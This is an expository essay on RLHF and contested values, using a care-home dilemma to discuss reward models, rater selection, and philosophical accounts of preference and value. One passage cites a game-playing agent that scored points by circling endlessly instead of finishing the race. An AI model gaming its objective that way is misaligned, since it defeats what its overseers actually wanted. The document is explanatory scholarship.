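# Collecting Human Feedback on Contested Values: What Raters Are Asked, Who Is Asked, and What the Model Learns

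## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers begin with a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next word across a huge body of text. A base model writes fluently, but it has no tendency to answer questions well, and it reproduces the insults and errors of its source material. Nobody has written down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually pick the better of two. Developers therefore collect such choices from raters (people whose judgements of a model's answers are used in training or evaluation), fit a statistical model to the choices, and train the language model towards the sort of answer that raters chose.

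This works without settling questions of value when the request is to convert a recipe to metric units. It is harder when a user asks whether to move their mother into a care home because she is eighty-four, lives alone and has started to fall. One answer stresses what children owe a parent and how the family might keep her at home. Another stresses the user's own life, including the job and the marriage that full-time caring would strain. A third presents both considerations and leaves the user to weigh them. Raters who agree on every fact may still choose different answers. What the model learns from them depends on how the developer asked the question, who answered it, and what the developer did with the disagreement.

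### From a choice to a score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the best-known early version of the method, OpenAI's InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI used a screening test to hire 40 contractors. They wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some their own and some from OpenAI's customers, and the researchers trained the base model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked several model-written answers, called candidate responses. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the language model wrote new answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training procedure adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

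In that last step, the reward model replaces the contractors, so any errors in how it predicts their judgements affect the training. In *Lecture 2* of his online course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert describes a safeguard: developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts too far from its starting point. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Some developers also replace raters with an AI judge that applies written rules.

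The method worked, as measured by raters' preferences. OpenAI's raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and raters who had supplied none of the training data preferred it at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues left open how the model performs on inputs where people disagree about what it should do.

In the care-home case, a rater might put the duty answer first, the balancing answer second and the own-life answer last. The developer can split that ranking into three results (duty beat balance, duty beat own-life, balance beat own-life) and train the reward model on them. Those results don't show that the rater nursed his own father for six years, or that he skimmed the third answer. Researchers call anything that affects a rater's choice but doesn't appear in the data "hidden context". The strength of a rater's preference is often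 lost too. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that some early projects had raters mark their choice on an eight-point scale, from strongly for one answer to strongly for the other, then reduced the mark to a plain win or loss before training the reward model. Meta's Llama 2 team did use the strength of a preference in training, Lambert reports, but dropped it for Llama 3 after the gains shrank at scale.

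A high ranking also shows only that the rater preferred an answer to the others shown. If none of the three care-home answers includes a question about what the mother herself wants, ranking them cannot reward the model for asking one.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

To get from wins to scores, most developers use a formula that dates from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. Give each answer a strength, some positive number *p*, and let the chance that answer A beats answer B be A's share of the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as *e* raised to a score *r*, which may take any value, gives

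$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself.

The reward model has to find scores that fit the recorded choices. For each choice the training procedure computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to what the rater actually did, and it adjusts the network to bring the average loss down. Suppose 100 raters each compare the duty answer, A, with the own-life answer, B, and 70 of them choose A. The average loss is lowest when the formula's probability equals the observed share:

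$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = 0.7 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

The average loss per choice is 0.69 with a gap of zero, 0.61 with a gap of 0.85, and 0.73 with a gap of 2. The loss is higher at 2 because the 30 choices for B penalise too much confidence in A. A real reward model fits many thousands of prompts at once, so its gap for this prompt will not be exactly 0.85, but these hundred choices pull it towards that value.

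The calculation did not use the raters' identities. In one hypothetical population of 100 raters, everyone is torn and would choose A over B seven times in ten. In another, 70 would always choose A and 30 would always choose B. If each person is asked once, the second population yields 70 choices for A and 30 for B, and the first yields roughly the same. Since the loss depends only on those counts, the best-fitting gap is about 0.85 in both, even though the raters are undecided in one population and firmly divided in the other. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, observe that fitting a single Bradley–Terry model treats differences between users as noise around a shared ranking, and under that assumption the considered view of a minority can drop out of the trained model.

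Repeating the question would separate the two populations. If each person compares the same two answers ten times, and each choice is an independent draw, only about 3 of the 100 torn raters will choose the same answer every time (0.7¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.028), while all of the settled raters will. In *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), an experiment on choices between snacks, most subjects answered consistently across ten repetitions of two questions. Nine of them ranked fruit snacks above a 3 Musketeers bar and the bar above M&M's, and six held the reverse order. The pooled choices of those fifteen people look like those of one person who leans 60/40 towards fruit snacks. People may well waver more over a parent's care than over chocolate, and a rater who remembers an earlier answer might repeat it just to seem consistent. The test is therefore imperfect, but it can detect a difference that does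 not show up when each person is asked only once.

Feedback datasets usually contain few comparisons from each person. Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, which Aiyer and Shao calculate is fewer than three votes per user on average. They cite a proof by Gölz and colleagues that one comparison per person is not enough to identify the option with the highest average benefit, however many people take part. Aiyer and Shao show that a modest number of repeated comparisons per person is enough. Longer rankings may also help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the mix of preferences among raters, and that rankings of three or more answers are needed. A developer who collects such rankings but trains on them as separate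 pairs loses some of that information.

The formula is still reasonable to use. Lambert calls it a useful approximation, not a law of nature, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, says it is useful because it provides a simple loss. The treatise also lists other things that affect real labels: ambiguity, fatigue, the instructions, the rater's expertise, and disagreement about values. Averaging is a sensible way to deal with fatigue, but whether it also suits the split over the care home depends on what kind of disagreement that is.

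### Facts, tastes and contested values

In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert compares a question about who the president of the United States is with a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. He prints two poems, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, without saying which is better. If raters split 70/30 over the president, one group is wrong, whereas the same split over the poems involves no error and matters little.

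Whether a daughter may put her marriage ahead of her mother's wish to stay at home is a contested value judgement, so the care home case fits neither pattern. Informed people disagree about it because they hold different values, and more information about the mother may not bring them to agree. It also matters whose view prevails, most of all to the mother.

However, a single answer to the user will contain all three sorts of material. The cost of a place in a care home and the likelihood of another fall are matters of fact, while the use of bullet points is a matter of taste. The rater makes one choice between whole answers, and any of the three may decide it. A rater who thinks the daughter should put her own life first may still choose the answer that favours duty because the other answer got the fees wrong.

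The categories also overlap, so asking about each separately would only partly help. If the mother has dementia and is no longer safe alone, a rater who puts duty first may think that duty requires moving her into care. Two raters who appear to disagree about values may therefore just be making different assumptions about the mother's condition. Tone is also hard to separate from the other categories. Some people will find a brisk, cheerful checklist for placing a parent in care practical, while others will find it callous, and finding it callous is hardly a matter of taste.

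Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) had the same difficulty in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, when they reviewed research on human feedback and tried to include only papers about preferences and values. They first put two machine translation papers with similar methods into different categories, because translation aims at a correct result but involves style at every step. They also found honesty hard to classify. They observe that an answer either cites a source for its claims or does not, but that people differ in how much more they trust an answer that does.

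People can dispute whether a model should answer a question even when the question has a factual answer. Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) uses the example of who won the 2020 US presidential election. Coyne accepts that there is a fact of the matter, but holds that whether a model should state it or decline to engage raises a question of democratic legitimacy. Many people would reply that a model that declines to state a settled fact has failed a factual task. So people's values also lead them to disagree about where the factual part of a question ends.

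### Why a rater's judgement should count

A developer who has recorded 70 choices for the duty answer and 30 for the own-life answer still has to justify letting those choices influence the model at all. Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, distinguishes three such justifications, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

On the extension account, raters apply the developer's own standard to more cases than the developer has time to judge. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the instructions, settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. They say the resulting model reflects the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". One argument for this arrangement is that a company has a legitimate interest, something like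 a property right, in how its product speaks to customers. Another is that responsibility stays with the company, which cannot blame its raters if the model gives a family terrible advice. Coyne also records the obvious objection that it is elitist and paternalistic for a handful of designers to decide for everyone. The arrangement also treats sincere disagreement with the developer's policy as error. If the policy is to leave such decisions to the user, a rater who ranks the duty answer above the balancing one has made a mistake, even if she believes a daughter has that duty to her mother.

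The evidence account assumes that raters know something the developer does not, so ignoring them would be irrational. Anthropic's early work comes closest to this account. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expect human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. They let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", and did not filter workers for agreement. Coyne classifies this as an example of the evidence account. It could equally be a disclaimer, since Bai and colleagues say they aimed to evaluate a training technique and did not mean to define the two words.

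Treating ratings as evidence requires the developer to decide what they are evidence of. If the target is a fact, such as a safe dose of a medicine, the developer wants qualified raters, and agreement among them is a good sign. If the target is what people in general value, the developer needs something like an opinion poll, and the 70/30 split is itself the finding. But a poll does not settle whether the model should give everyone the majority's answer, present both views, or ask the user which consideration weighs more. Coyne goes further and holds that ratings should not be treated as evidence at all where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. That seems too strong, since a developer may have good reason to find out how opinion divides before choosing a policy, but he is right that the choice of policy then needs a separate justification.

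On the authority account, raters have a right to decide because of who they are, whether or not they have spotted a truth that others missed. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. He concedes that no individual rater has this right, but a group might acquire it if its members came from the general population through random selection or another representative procedure, and if the developer agreed to be bound by the result. The democratic argument for this is that a model's answers affect the public, so the public should have a say in high-impact decisions about them. Kirk and colleagues similarly argue that it is dangerous for small independent groups to make moral judgements with broad social effects. The closest technical example in Coyne's survey is jury learning, a 2022 method by Gordon and colleagues, in which whoever deploys a classifier states openly which groups of people should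 determine its output, and in what proportions.

One can reasonably doubt whether raters on a company's payroll can have authority over it, since the company writes the questions and decides how to count the answers. Coyne replies that governments set up agencies at arm's length and accept their decisions. This reply holds for a developer that stays at arm's length from its raters, but he admits that developers seldom explicitly agree to accept raters' decisions.

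These accounts cannot always be combined. Screening raters for agreement with the developer makes sense under the extension account but removes the independence that the authority account requires. Coyne warns in particular against presenting a model as the product of other people's judgement while the developer keeps control, because this appears to shift blame to the raters without giving them any power. Raters may not know which role they have. InstructGPT's contractors were told to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but not whether to apply the company's standard, the community's or their own. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why raters so often disagree. This is plausible, but he offers no experiment to test it.

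### Who the raters were

Kirk and colleagues collected 95 papers on steering language models with human feedback, which make it possible to check how far any of these accounts fitted actual practice up to early 2023. In 50 of the papers, researchers trained modern large language models. Another 22 came from 2014 to 2019 and used older systems. The work in those 22 was aimed at better translations and smoother dialogue, not at human values. Researchers began to discuss values when they turned to large models, but they did not define their terms clearly. Across the literature, "preference" could mean practical usefulness, stylistic taste or a principle of behaviour. "Value" could mean acceptable social conduct, or merely a tendency to make decisions unlikely to cause harm.

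Most of the papers relied on fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate the model. In Anthropic's project, 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a question-answering system that searches the web, reports that the top five of its 56 contractors provided around half of the data. In at least 13 papers, the authors did part of the work themselves. Kirk and colleagues describe the typical rater as an English-speaking crowdworker in the United States, aged 25 to 34, with a master's degree, but this description can draw only on the papers that reported who their raters were. Just nine of the 50 had solid documentation, such as a demographic breakdown. Anthropic's was one of the nine, so its dependence on 20 people is known partly because the company was more open than most.

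Twenty people are enough to extend a developer's standard if they understand it. But they are poor evidence of what the public thinks about ageing parents, and they have no plausible claim to decide the question for the public. So on contested values, most of this work could have supported only extension out of the three accounts, including work that let raters interpret its terms.

The review stops at February 2023. Practice has changed since then, but outsiders still cannot see much of it. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular models. It is not publicly known how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much comes from other AI systems.

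## What counts as a preference and what counts as a value

A preference is a comparison between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a subjective evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". A rater who ranks the three care-home answers has expressed preferences among them, whatever her reasons.

Economists usually turn such a ranking into numbers. A utility function *u* gives each option a number so that, for any two options *x* and *y*,

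$$x \succsim y \iff u(x) \ge u(y)$$

where the left-hand side means that the person ranks *x* at least as high as *y*. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the ranking is complete (the person can compare every pair) and transitive (if she ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *z*, then she ranks *x* at least as high as *z*). A reward model's score is supposed to do the same job for answers. Completeness may look like a technicality, but much of the dispute about values turns on it.

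People mean several things by "prefer". Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, observes that we find out what people prefer by asking which option they would choose, which they like better, or which they think would be better. One person's answers to these questions can differ. A daughter may think it would be better to bring her mother home, like the idea of keeping her evenings free, and end up choosing whichever care home has a room available.

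Preferences also differ in the evidence behind them. An observer infers a revealed preference from what someone does, such as what they buy or click on. A stated preference is what someone says they want. For language models, it helps to use "stated preference" only for what a person wants from a model in general, and "contextual preference" for a rater's choice between actual answers. An informed preference is what a person would favour if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well, and nobody can observe it directly.

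A contextual preference can be mistaken for a revealed one because a rater's click looks like behaviour, but the rater who picks the duty answer will not have to pay for a stairlift or help anyone out of the bath. Even real conduct is hard to interpret, because it depends on what people believe as well as what they want. If the daughter picks a home for its physiotherapy, unaware that the physiotherapist left in March, her choice is a poor guide to how she ranks the homes as they are. Hausman (2023) calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable" in a reply to three critics who disputed this and other parts of his account.

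### Six things a model could align with

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, sets out six possible targets for an AI system in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He does not discuss what data each target would need, so the last column below is inferred from his definitions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) supports two of the rows. It links revealed preferences to methods that infer a person's goals from their behaviour, and informed preferences to methods that try to correct for cognitive biases.

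| Target | What the model does for the daughter | What a developer might collect |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Does exactly what she typed | Requests, with judgements of whether each answer carried them out |
| Expressed intentions | Does what she meant | Users' accounts of what they were after |
| Revealed preferences | Does what her past conduct suggests she prefers | Clicks, purchases and other choices |
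| Informed preferences | Does what she would want if she were rational and informed | Choices that people make after they have had information and time |
| Interests or well-being | Does what is best for her | Evidence on health, security, relationships and how such decisions turned out |
| Values | Does what it morally ought to do, by her standards or her society's | Principles that people endorse, with their reasons |

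Gabriel objects to each. Instructions go wrong when a system takes them literally. His examples are King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and a software agent that ran up points in a boat-racing game by circling endlessly without finishing the race. A system that understood intentions would avoid such mistakes, but people can intend foolish or harmful things. If the daughter means to sell her mother's house before telling her about the care home, understanding that intention doesn't settle whether the model should help.

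He grants that data on revealed preferences is accessible, that economists have studied the approach closely, and that it could help a system react in real time. The technical problem is that many different goals can explain the same behaviour. A daughter who visits every Sunday may enjoy the visits, dread the guilt of missing one, or hope to inherit. Developers can also learn little from behaviour about situations people seldom face, such as deciding on a parent's care, which most families do only once or twice.

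Gabriel's moral objections go further. People choose things that harm them, have preferences about how others should live, and sometimes want others to suffer. He also quotes the economist Amartya Sen on how people with few opportunities may become reconciled to having little. A daughter who has always done the family's care work may not think to want her brothers' help, and a model that learned from what she does would not suggest it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. It gives the example of a person who clicks on a link without benefiting from it or expressing any value they hold.

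Informed preferences remove some of these errors, but a developer cannot observe them directly, so someone has to decide what counts as a correction. Correcting a preference also does not guarantee that its aim is decent. Following David Hume, Gabriel notes that a person can have full information and reason soundly about how to reach a goal, whatever the goal is. A son who wants his mother's house may be well informed. Some philosophers reply that a rational person must also choose worthwhile ends, so a life spent counting blades of grass would be irrational. Gabriel sets this view aside because people disagree too much about which ends are worthwhile.

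People disagree less about interests. Most accept that health, shelter, autonomy and close relationships are part of a good life. But something can be in my interest without my being entitled to it, such as money I could steal. A model that served only the daughter's interests would also have no way to weigh them against her mother's, and weighing them is most of the difficulty in the care-home case.

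Gabriel thinks values are the most promising target because moral principles can combine the other targets, for example by letting people direct a system as they wish so long as it harms nobody else. He avoids the question of whether there are objective moral facts, since in practice developers could only align a system with beliefs about value. They would still need to know which principles to use and who has the right to pick them. One of his candidates gives priority to the worst-off, which may favour the mother. Another puts relationships first, so the model would consider how the move affects the whole family. He concludes that the task is to find a fair way for people who disagree to choose principles, which shifts the question from what a value is to how to select one.

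Researchers have mostly worked with preferences instead. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and judged that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in. Only 9% treated principles as the basis of values. These figures are uncertain. The readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but their average kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was only 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. The sample also came from papers that cite four influential works, three of them on RLHF, so preference data was bound to feature heavily. Still, the result fits the 2023 review by Kirk and colleagues, which found that definitions were inconsistent. As Lambert points out, "value" in reinforcement learning also means a numerical estimate of future reward, and papers on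 RLHF do not always make clear which meaning applies.

### Wanting, and approving of what one wants

Several philosophers have argued that a value is a different kind of thing from a preference. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who wishes he did not crave the drug. The craving is a first-order desire, which is a desire to do something, while the wish is a second-order desire, which is a desire about which desires to have. If the addict also wants his desire to abstain to determine what he does, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. Such an addict can sensibly complain that the force driving him to the drug is not his own. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who has no view about which of his conflicting desires he should act on.

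Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants a drug but wishes he didn't. Raters can be in the same position over small things. A rater may choose an answer about care homes because it opens by praising the user's devotion, and on reflection wish that flattery didn't work on her. The comparison records only her choice. A developer who followed Frankfurt would also ask raters whether they stand by their choices.

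Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. If the rater wishes to resist flattery only because she fears looking gullible, it is unclear why that wish should outrank her enjoyment of praise. A standard by which she judges her desires seems to be missing.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on richer models of value for AI, cites Charles Taylor's essay "What is human agency?", which distinguishes weak from strong evaluation. In weak evaluation, a person weighs options by how much she wants them, as when she chooses between two holidays, and she rejects one only because it gets in the way of something she wants more. In strong evaluation, she judges the desires themselves as admirable or shabby, brave or cowardly. A daughter who could afford full-time help for her mother at home, and so didn't have to choose between competing desires, might still think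 it shabby to want her mother out of sight.

A workable test is how a rater judges someone who chose differently. If she favours the duty answer but thinks the other person merely has different tastes, she is expressing a preference. If she thinks that person has fallen short in some way, a value is involved. A developer could look for such judgements by recording the words raters use, such as "callous" or "selfish". But people differ in how readily they voice these judgements, so a rater who has cared for a parent for ten years and says little could seem to have fewer values than a more fluent one.

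Sen drew a similar distinction in economics. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he criticised the assumption that people always pursue their own interest, and contrasted two ways they depart from it. With sympathy, another person's suffering makes me feel worse, so I help partly for my own sake. With commitment, I act because I think I should, even if I expect to be worse off. A daughter who brings her mother home because she can't bear to think of her alone acts from sympathy. If she would sleep better with her mother in care but makes the same choice because of a promise, she acts from commitment.

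Sen concluded that one ranking is not enough to describe a person. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) recounts that the economist John Harsanyi had already proposed two, one for a person's ethical preferences and one for their subjective preferences, but this leaves no basis for choosing when they conflict. Sen added a ranking of the rankings. The daughter might have one ranking that reflects her own comfort, another that also counts her mother's, and a third that reflects what she thinks she owes. Her moral view would be how she orders these three, regardless of which one she manages to act on this month.

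### Preferences as the product of reasons

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply these arguments to how developers train models. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which combines four views: people's behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of their preferences; rational agents maximise expected utility; a system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences; and a system aligned with many people should satisfy their combined preferences. On their account, most alignment methods assume at least two of these views, and RLHF assumes that a single reward function can represent what people prefer.

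The central claim of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that people construct preferences out of reasons and values. "Preference" is a thin concept because it covers only how someone ranks the options, not the reasons for the ranking. Concepts such as honesty, health and helpfulness are thick because they both describe and evaluate something. A developer who doesn't know someone's reasons has little basis for predicting what that person would endorse in a new situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in stages. A person evaluates the options separately under each concept that matters to her, then trades the results off against one another as far as she can, and then decides.

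The words "as far as she can" matter because the daughter's preferences may be incomplete. Suppose she cannot say whether moving her mother is better or worse than keeping her at home. If she considered the options equally good, any small improvement to one, such as £20 a month off the fees, would settle the matter. It almost certainly would not, so she neither ranks one option above the other nor ranks them as equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because a utility function gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

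RLHF hides the difference between raters who think two answers are equally good and raters who can't compare them. If the rating screen requires a choice, a rater who can't compare the answers might as well choose at random. If many raters do this, they will split about 50/50, and the Bradley–Terry formula will give the answers equal scores. Suppose the developer then improves one answer slightly by tidying its list of local services. Raters who thought the answers were equally good should start to prefer the improved one, but the split among raters who couldn't compare them may hardly change. The equal scores were wrong for this second group from the start, but only the follow-up comparison reveals the error.

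One could object that the daughter has a ranking but has not yet worked out what it is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences appear to be incomplete, though in any single case it is hard to tell whether someone lacks a ranking or is just unsure of it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not reject reward models altogether. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or check their maths homework, they usually know how to trade quality against cost or time against comfort, and one number can sum up the result. The problem arises with a general-purpose assistant that people use in every part of their lives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want such a system to follow standards suited to its role as an assistant, negotiated by everyone with a stake. For the care-home question, this probably favours the balancing answer. But people who disagree about duties to parents may also disagree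 about what a good assistant should say about those duties, so Gabriel's problem of who decides remains.

### The preference theorist's reply

A defender of preferences can accept nearly all of this and still deny that values are a separate kind of thing. On this view, a value is a preference that is stable over time and general across situations. Hausman takes preferences in economics to be total comparative evaluations, which already include every consideration the person thinks relevant, including moral ones. People who act from commitment then simply prefer some things to their own comfort. The addict prefers being free of the craving to having it, and Sen's ranking of rankings is itself a preference ranking.

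The same defender can put values inside the utility function. Let *f*₁ measure how far an answer honours duties to a parent and *f*₂ how far it protects the daughter's own life, and write

$$u(x) = w_1 f_1(x) + w_2 f_2(x)$$

A person who values duty has a large weight *w*₁ that stays about the same across questions. Defining values this way keeps them measurable and guards against a weakness of the rival view, since people profess many values that make no difference to what they would choose.

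Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this proposal to treat values as features of a utility function, but they give two reasons why it falls short. First, it still assumes that the weights always exist, so it cannot represent a preferential gap. Second, it makes concepts such as helpfulness look simpler than they are, as if a rater could read them off the text as quantities. To judge whether an answer helps the daughter, a rater has to work out what she is trying to achieve and then whether the answer brings her closer to it.

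Two imaginary raters, Ruth and Martin, have chosen the duty answer in every version of the care-home question so far. Ruth believes that children owe their parents a say in how they live, while Martin has always disliked institutions. Each has a stable, general preference for keeping the mother at home, so each has a value according to the reply as stated. Then the developer changes one fact, so that the mother has asked to move because her friend lives in the care home. Ruth switches to the other answer, but Martin still chooses the duty answer.

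The preference theorist will say that the developer hadn't collected enough preferences, and this is right. Comparisons that covered the mother's wishes, her health, the quality of the home and so on would have shown the difference between Ruth and Martin. This makes the two views hard to tell apart by prediction alone. But ten such facts with two settings each give 1,024 versions of one question, and Ruth could have explained herself in a sentence. The distinction is therefore useful in practice, even to someone who sees no philosophical point in it. Collecting values as text has its own problems, the first being that people's explanations may not be true.

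Predicting people's choices also leaves out the standards they hold themselves to. Suppose Ruth, after two years of broken nights, puts her mother in a home against her mother's wishes. An observer who knows only her choices will conclude that she preferred her sleep, or that her preferences changed. Ruth may say that she did wrong, or that her exhaustion excused her, and both claims refer to a standard that she still holds and did not meet. A preference theorist can restate them as a preference that she had acted otherwise, but this loses the thought that her mother has a fair complaint. People also criticise and defend values in ways that they don't criticise and defend tastes. If someone asks Ruth why she favoured the duty answer, "because I tend to favour such answers" doesn't answer the question. The case for treating values separately therefore seems strong when a model gives advice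 that affects somebody else, and weak when it arranges a grocery order.

### Maps of what people value

Social scientists have measured values for decades, and a developer might hope to use their results. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz reasoned that every society has to meet people's biological needs, coordinate their dealings with one another and keep the group going. From this he derived ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. In a study he published in 1992, people in 20 countries rated 56 items as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 for something opposed to their values to 7 for something supremely important. Schwartz plotted the items so that those with similar patterns of ratings lay close together, and in most samples the ten values formed a rough circle. People who value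 tradition tend to value conformity, which is next to it on the circle, while people who value stimulation tend to care less about both. The questionnaire measures how important people say each value is relative to the others.

Smart and colleagues object that Schwartz treats values as a fixed, universal set that an individual ranks, while fieldwork shows that values depend more on circumstances. They also call the theory ultimately monistic, an odd label for a theory of ten values that conflict with one another. Their first objection does apply here. Two people who both give a 7 to respect for parents and elders, one of Schwartz's conformity items, may disagree completely about whether respect requires keeping a mother at home.

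Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built their theory from answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries the same questions. Their statistical analysis found that many of the differences between countries lie along two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and draws on questions about God, obedience in children, abortion, national pride and authority. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and draws on questions about economic security, trust, happiness, homosexuality and signing petitions. Their map of countries along these dimensions shows national averages. Within a country, the same answers are less strongly correlated, so a person's nationality is weak evidence of that person's position on either dimension.

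Jonathan Haidt and colleagues based moral foundations theory on five themes that recur in anthropological and evolutionary accounts of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In their questionnaire, people rate how relevant various considerations, such as whether someone suffered, are to judging right and wrong, and how much they agree with a set of moral statements. In the United States, liberals tend to give care and fairness much more weight than the other foundations, while conservatives tend to weight all five more evenly. A 2023 revision split fairness into equality and proportionality, so the number of foundations depends partly on how finely researchers divide them.

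A developer could use any of these questionnaires to describe a group of raters and check how far they differ from the public, but the answers don't settle what a model should do. Gabriel relies on the distinction between facts and values to argue that nobody can work out what ought to happen just by studying what people do or believe, because people can be mistaken. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey asked whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. If 80% of people in a country said yes, it wouldn't follow that a model should tell a daughter there to keep her mother at home. The majority may be wrong, or she may belong to the other 20%. Even people who agree that children owe their parents care may not want a chatbot to press the point.

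As with any opinion poll, the developer still needs a separate reason to let the majority's view shape the answer. Gabriel argues that shared moral beliefs help communities cooperate, so it may be prudent for AI systems to respect them. But that is an argument about consequences, and somebody has to make and defend it, because it isn't in the data.

### Words that everyone can agree on

Developers have often avoided choosing among these frameworks by asking raters about qualities that hardly anyone opposes, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) doubt that this agreement is substantial. They borrow the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an empty signifier, a term with no fixed meaning that different groups can support because each interprets it in its own way, and apply it mainly to "alignment". In their review of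 the same year, Kirk and colleagues argue that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are likewise unobjectionable only because they are abstract and nobody has defined them precisely.

A mission statement can leave such a term vague, but a developer who collects data has to hire particular people and give them particular instructions, so the data will reflect somebody's meaning of the term. Anthropic's crowdworkers used their own meanings of "helpful" and "harmless". In the care-home case, one rater may find the answer that puts the daughter's own life first harmful because it encourages her to abandon her mother, while another may find the answer that stresses duty harmful because it will wear the daughter out. Both raters are applying the word "harmless" sincerely, but the dataset will record their different judgements under the same label. Kirk and colleagues worry most that a company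 will then present a few American crowdworkers' interpretation as if it were everyone's.

They recommend that developers say which qualities they are measuring and whether raters should apply a supplied definition or their own. This would make the disagreement visible but not settle it, because a developer who defines "harmful" to include wearing out a carer is still taking a side.

The best reply to the argument appears in the same paper, under the heading "Disputing alignment at the margins, not the extremes", and it is that vague words can have clear cases. Nearly everyone accepts the right to life in declarations of human rights, even though people disagree about what it means for abortion. Raters likewise don't need a definition to see that a model shouldn't help anyone to injure people or destroy property. The paper quotes a Polish dictionary of 1745 that defined a horse by saying that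 everyone can see what a horse is. If the daughter asked how to leave her mother alone for a fortnight without the neighbours noticing, Ruth and Martin would both rightly call a cheerful how-to guide harmful.

The reply is right about cases like that one, which an assistant must handle correctly before subtler cases are worth discussing. Calling "harmless" empty is also an overstatement, because the word at least rules out the how-to guide. But a high rate of agreement on "harmless" may show only that most of the developer's prompts were easy. If raters agree on 95 clear cases out of 100 and split evenly on the other five, including the question about the care home, they still appear to share a standard.

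## Asking people for their values directly

A developer who wants to know why Ruth chose the duty answer could ask her. But she might reply "respect", which is another value nearly everyone supports, and a list of such values from 500 people would not tell a model what to write to the daughter. A method that collects values directly needs a format precise enough to guide an answer and a way to handle conflicting values.

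Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose a method called moral graph elicitation. A chatbot interviews people about what matters in a difficult conversation and writes each person's value on a card. Participants then judge which values are wiser than others, and these judgements link the cards into a graph that a developer could use as a training target.

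### The interview and the value card

Klingefjord and colleagues start from Charles Taylor's idea that values are the criteria people use to make choices, except those that are merely instrumental. Someone who picks a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something she cares about for its own sake.

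To make such criteria concrete, they ask what a person pays attention to when she chooses. They define a value as a set of considerations that people often use together in one kind of situation. By this definition, "honesty" covers several values. One honest person considers how strong the evidence for her claims is, another how her words could mislead, and a third whether she is being true to herself.

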